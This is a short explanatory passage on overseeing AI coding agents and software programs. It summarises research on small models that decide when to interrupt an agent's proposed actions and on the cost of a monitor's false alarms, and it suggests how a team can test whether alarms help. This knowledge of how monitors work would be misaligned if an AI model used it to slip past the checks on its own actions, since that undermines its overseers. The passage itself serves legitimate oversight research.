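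Deciding when to intervene is hard even in hindsight. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read each action a coding agent proposes and either allow it, send it back with advice or pause for human input. To make the training data, GPT-5.5 marked points in recorded runs where an intervention seemed justified, and human auditors rejected a quarter of its suggestions. The small models learned to intervene only when doing so would probably help the agent finish its task, instead of correcting every imperfect action. With this oversight, agents completed up to 14% more on a set of 50 software tasks and up to 10% more on tasks with missing details.

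A monitor that raises frequent false alarms can still be useful if each one causes little disruption. Cao and colleagues tested a monitor that reacted to almost any unusual behaviour, including in more than half of the cases where the program was coping well with a change. They replayed ten-day deployments of the server programs and measured how much of the normal performance remained. The programs kept 74% with their own checks and 89% with the oversensitive monitor. When every repair session was counted as the loss of a full day's performance, the figures were 70% and 81%. The monitor did worse than the programs' own checks when the programs were still working, because the repair sessions then reduced performance without fixing anything.

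A team can measure this trade-off for its own probe by withholding a random tenth of the alarms on low-risk code and letting those changes go through the usual process. If these changes cause no more bugs than those whose alarms were shown, and are merged sooner, the alarms are doing more harm than good.
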